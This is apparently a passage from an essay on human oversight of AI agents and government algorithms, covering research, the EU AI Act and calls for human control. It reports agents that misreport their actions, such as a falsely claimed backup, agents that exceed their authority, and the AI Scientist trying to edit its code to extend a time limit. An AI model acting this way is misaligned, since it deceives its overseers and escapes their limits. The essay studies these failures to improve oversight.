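People overseeing AI agents may not notice the worst failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues sorted failures that people had described on Reddit into 23 categories, such as exceeding the authority the user gave or misreporting what the agent had done. They then asked 73 experienced users about them. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than those who had only imagined it. These are opinions, and people may consider a failure severe partly because it is hidden, but falsely reporting that a backup was made is clearly both severe and hard to notice.

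In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its user relaxes. (Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so the two papers are not independent.) Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, they list four things an overseer needs: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. Designers tend to supply the last one, usually as a pause button, which is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. In one of their examples, experiments run by Sakana AI's research agent, the AI Scientist, exceeded their time limit. The agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, which someone who saw only the results might never have discovered.

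Baum and colleagues would have the overseer do much of her work before the agent starts. They imagine a professor whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approves each reply, she might as well write them herself, and if she reads only a monthly summary, she'll learn too late that the agent promised the same laboratory space to two people. Instead, she writes down her rules and priorities in advance, along with the situations in which the agent must stop and ask. For example, the agent might have to keep unpublished results confidential and pass on any message from a journalist. Afterwards, she reads the records and revises the rules.

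They describe this as a way to make an agent track "distal" reasons, meaning broad commitments such as the standing of her research group, as well as the "proximal" reasons for sending a particular reply. A human secretary learns such commitments over years in the office, while an agent may need them in writing. The scheme can fail if she writes a bad rule, the system translates a good rule badly, the agent doesn't comply, or she misses the problem when she reads the records. It also gives her a duty to answer for what the agent does, even if she wasn't at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. That seems fair to a professor who chose the agent and wrote its rules, but it would be unfair to the nurse, who did neither.

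Their paper is a philosophical proposal, and they acknowledge that rules written in advance can create an illusion of control. Nobody anticipates every situation, so the professor still has to be reachable and willing to read what the agent sends her.

### A rule that someone must check

If oversight often fails, a law that requires it may do harm. Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that such rules create a false sense of security and let agencies adopt flawed algorithms without being held accountable for the results. Suppose a council wants software that scores families for the risk of benefit fraud, and critics show that the scores are often wrong. The council promises that a caseworker will review each score. This doesn't make the scores more accurate, but it takes away the critics' best argument, and the council can tell the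 next family wrongly accused of fraud that a human made the decision.

Green wrote before today's language models, but the criticism still applies to better models because it is about using an untested safeguard to justify adopting software. It would be unfair to a council that had measured its caseworkers' reviews and found that they removed most of the errors. An agency that relies on human review should therefore have to show that the review works before the software affects anyone.

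Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes some way towards this. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but the Act excludes military uses. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risks, the context and how autonomously the system operates. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

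- understand its abilities and limits well enough to spot problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

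These duties were due to apply to most uses on the high-risk list from 2 August 2026. The changes that the EU institutions agreed in May moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as lifts.

The article requires more than a person's presence, and its requirement that overseers have authority would have helped officials who doubted a decision. But an overseer who is aware of automation bias may still fail to resist it, and the law sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind barely address whether anyone can realistically meet them at each decision. A company could comply by providing a training course and a stop button, and still have a reviewer who increases the number of errors from 50 to 54.

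### Comparing the remedies

Asking for the user's view first is meant to prevent anchoring. A doctor who records her own diagnosis before she sees the system's can compare the two, and can later check from the record how often each was right. The Swedish breast-screening study, in which a radiologist and an AI read each scan separately, is evidence that independent judgements can work well together. This approach takes longer because the doctor does the whole job herself. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

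Presenting both sides addresses a different weakness, which is that a user who hears only one option may never think of another. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggested it after the trial in which analysts mostly adopted the choices their agent argued for. That trial shows the effect of one-sided advice, but it's weaker evidence that two-sided advice would fix the problem, because the agent would write both arguments and could make one stronger. Presenting both sides suits a choice between two defensible measures of productivity, but it would be a bad way to present a drug dose, because a good argument for the wrong dose makes that dose more tempting.

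Requiring approval only for actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse saves the user's attention for the few actions that need it. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students use an agent for five tasks and rate each from 1 to 5. Students most wanted the agent to ask before emailing a professor (4.65), and they trusted it least with that task (3.10). Checking which file to submit for a grade had higher stakes but didn't cause the same reaction, apparently because students could verify the answer. Some regretted delegating even when the agent did the task well, because it hadn't shown them what it was about to do. The sample was small, and the study measured what students wanted, not whether asking them prevented mistakes. Still, it suggests that a rule based on stakes alone would require approval for the wrong actions.

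Even if each agent needs few approvals, they add up when one person oversees many agents. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise well, and say that organizations need to establish how many agents one person can oversee well. The number will be lower for difficult and sensitive work. A company that assigns thirty agents to one employee is setting this number in practice, even if it hasn't tested whether one person can supervise that many.

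Graded permissions turn such limits into a fixed scale. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels for AI in medicine: supplying information (A0), giving advice (A1), carrying out an action that a clinician has confirmed (A2), acting within set bounds (A3) and managing care adaptively (A4). Delegation starts at A3 on their scale, because the system then acts without a clinician authorising the particular case. By that standard, Utah's prescription renewals are at A2 while a physician approves each one, and move to A3 when the physician reviews them only afterwards.

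Levels are assigned to a task in a particular setting, so one product can be at A3 for renewals and A1 for diagnosis. Liu and Liu want a system to move up only after there is evidence from the place where it will operate, and to move down when the conditions that made it safe no longer hold. They also say that staying at A1 or A2 may be the right choice. But they don't claim that their scheme makes delegated action safe, and nobody has yet shown that different assessors would assign the same system to the same level. The scheme's boundary also depends on formal authority. It requires informed approval at A2, so somebody has to check that a physician isn't approving every renewal without looking.

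Mitchell and colleagues suggest providing that check by inserting known mistakes into a system's output and counting how many the overseer catches. If she misses too many, she gets a break, a different task or more training. A hospital that did this and had a second doctor examine a sample of her overrides could replace my 30% and 2% in the review calculation with its own figures. It would have to remove the planted mistakes before they reached a patient. Staff could reasonably object to constant testing, particularly if the results affect their pay. Mitchell and colleagues recognise that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

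Refusing to delegate a decision to AI avoids the problem of oversight. The case for refusing is strongest when the decision is evaluative, affects someone who had no say in delegating it, and leaves a reviewer nothing to check it against. But the AI should be compared with the people who would decide instead. If they are as inconsistent as the asylum judges, it might be better to leave the decision with them and use software to flag similar cases that ended differently.

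### Calls for humans to stay in control

Politicians and AI companies have started to ask for human control on a much larger scale. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

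OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

Neither call settles which humans should be in control. Both could be met if Altman had a great deal of control while a parliament and a woman whose benefit has stopped had none. It is also unclear what the humans in control should control. Shutting down a model, deciding what it is for and overturning one of its decisions are separate powers, and a government could keep the first but lose the other two in practice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions would at least make the demand more specific, because each signatory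 would have to name the people whose reasons a system tracks and the people who understand it well enough to answer for it.

Perplexity, the yardstick that OpenAI's leaders suggest, measures how well a model predicts text, so it doesn't show whether human oversight works. A model could stay below any agreed limit while its users approve everything it proposes. The British plan for independent checks is more promising if the checks also cover the people overseeing the systems. Governments that sign the compact could start by publishing, for each system that makes decisions about citizens, how often a person changed the outcome and how often the change turned out to be right.
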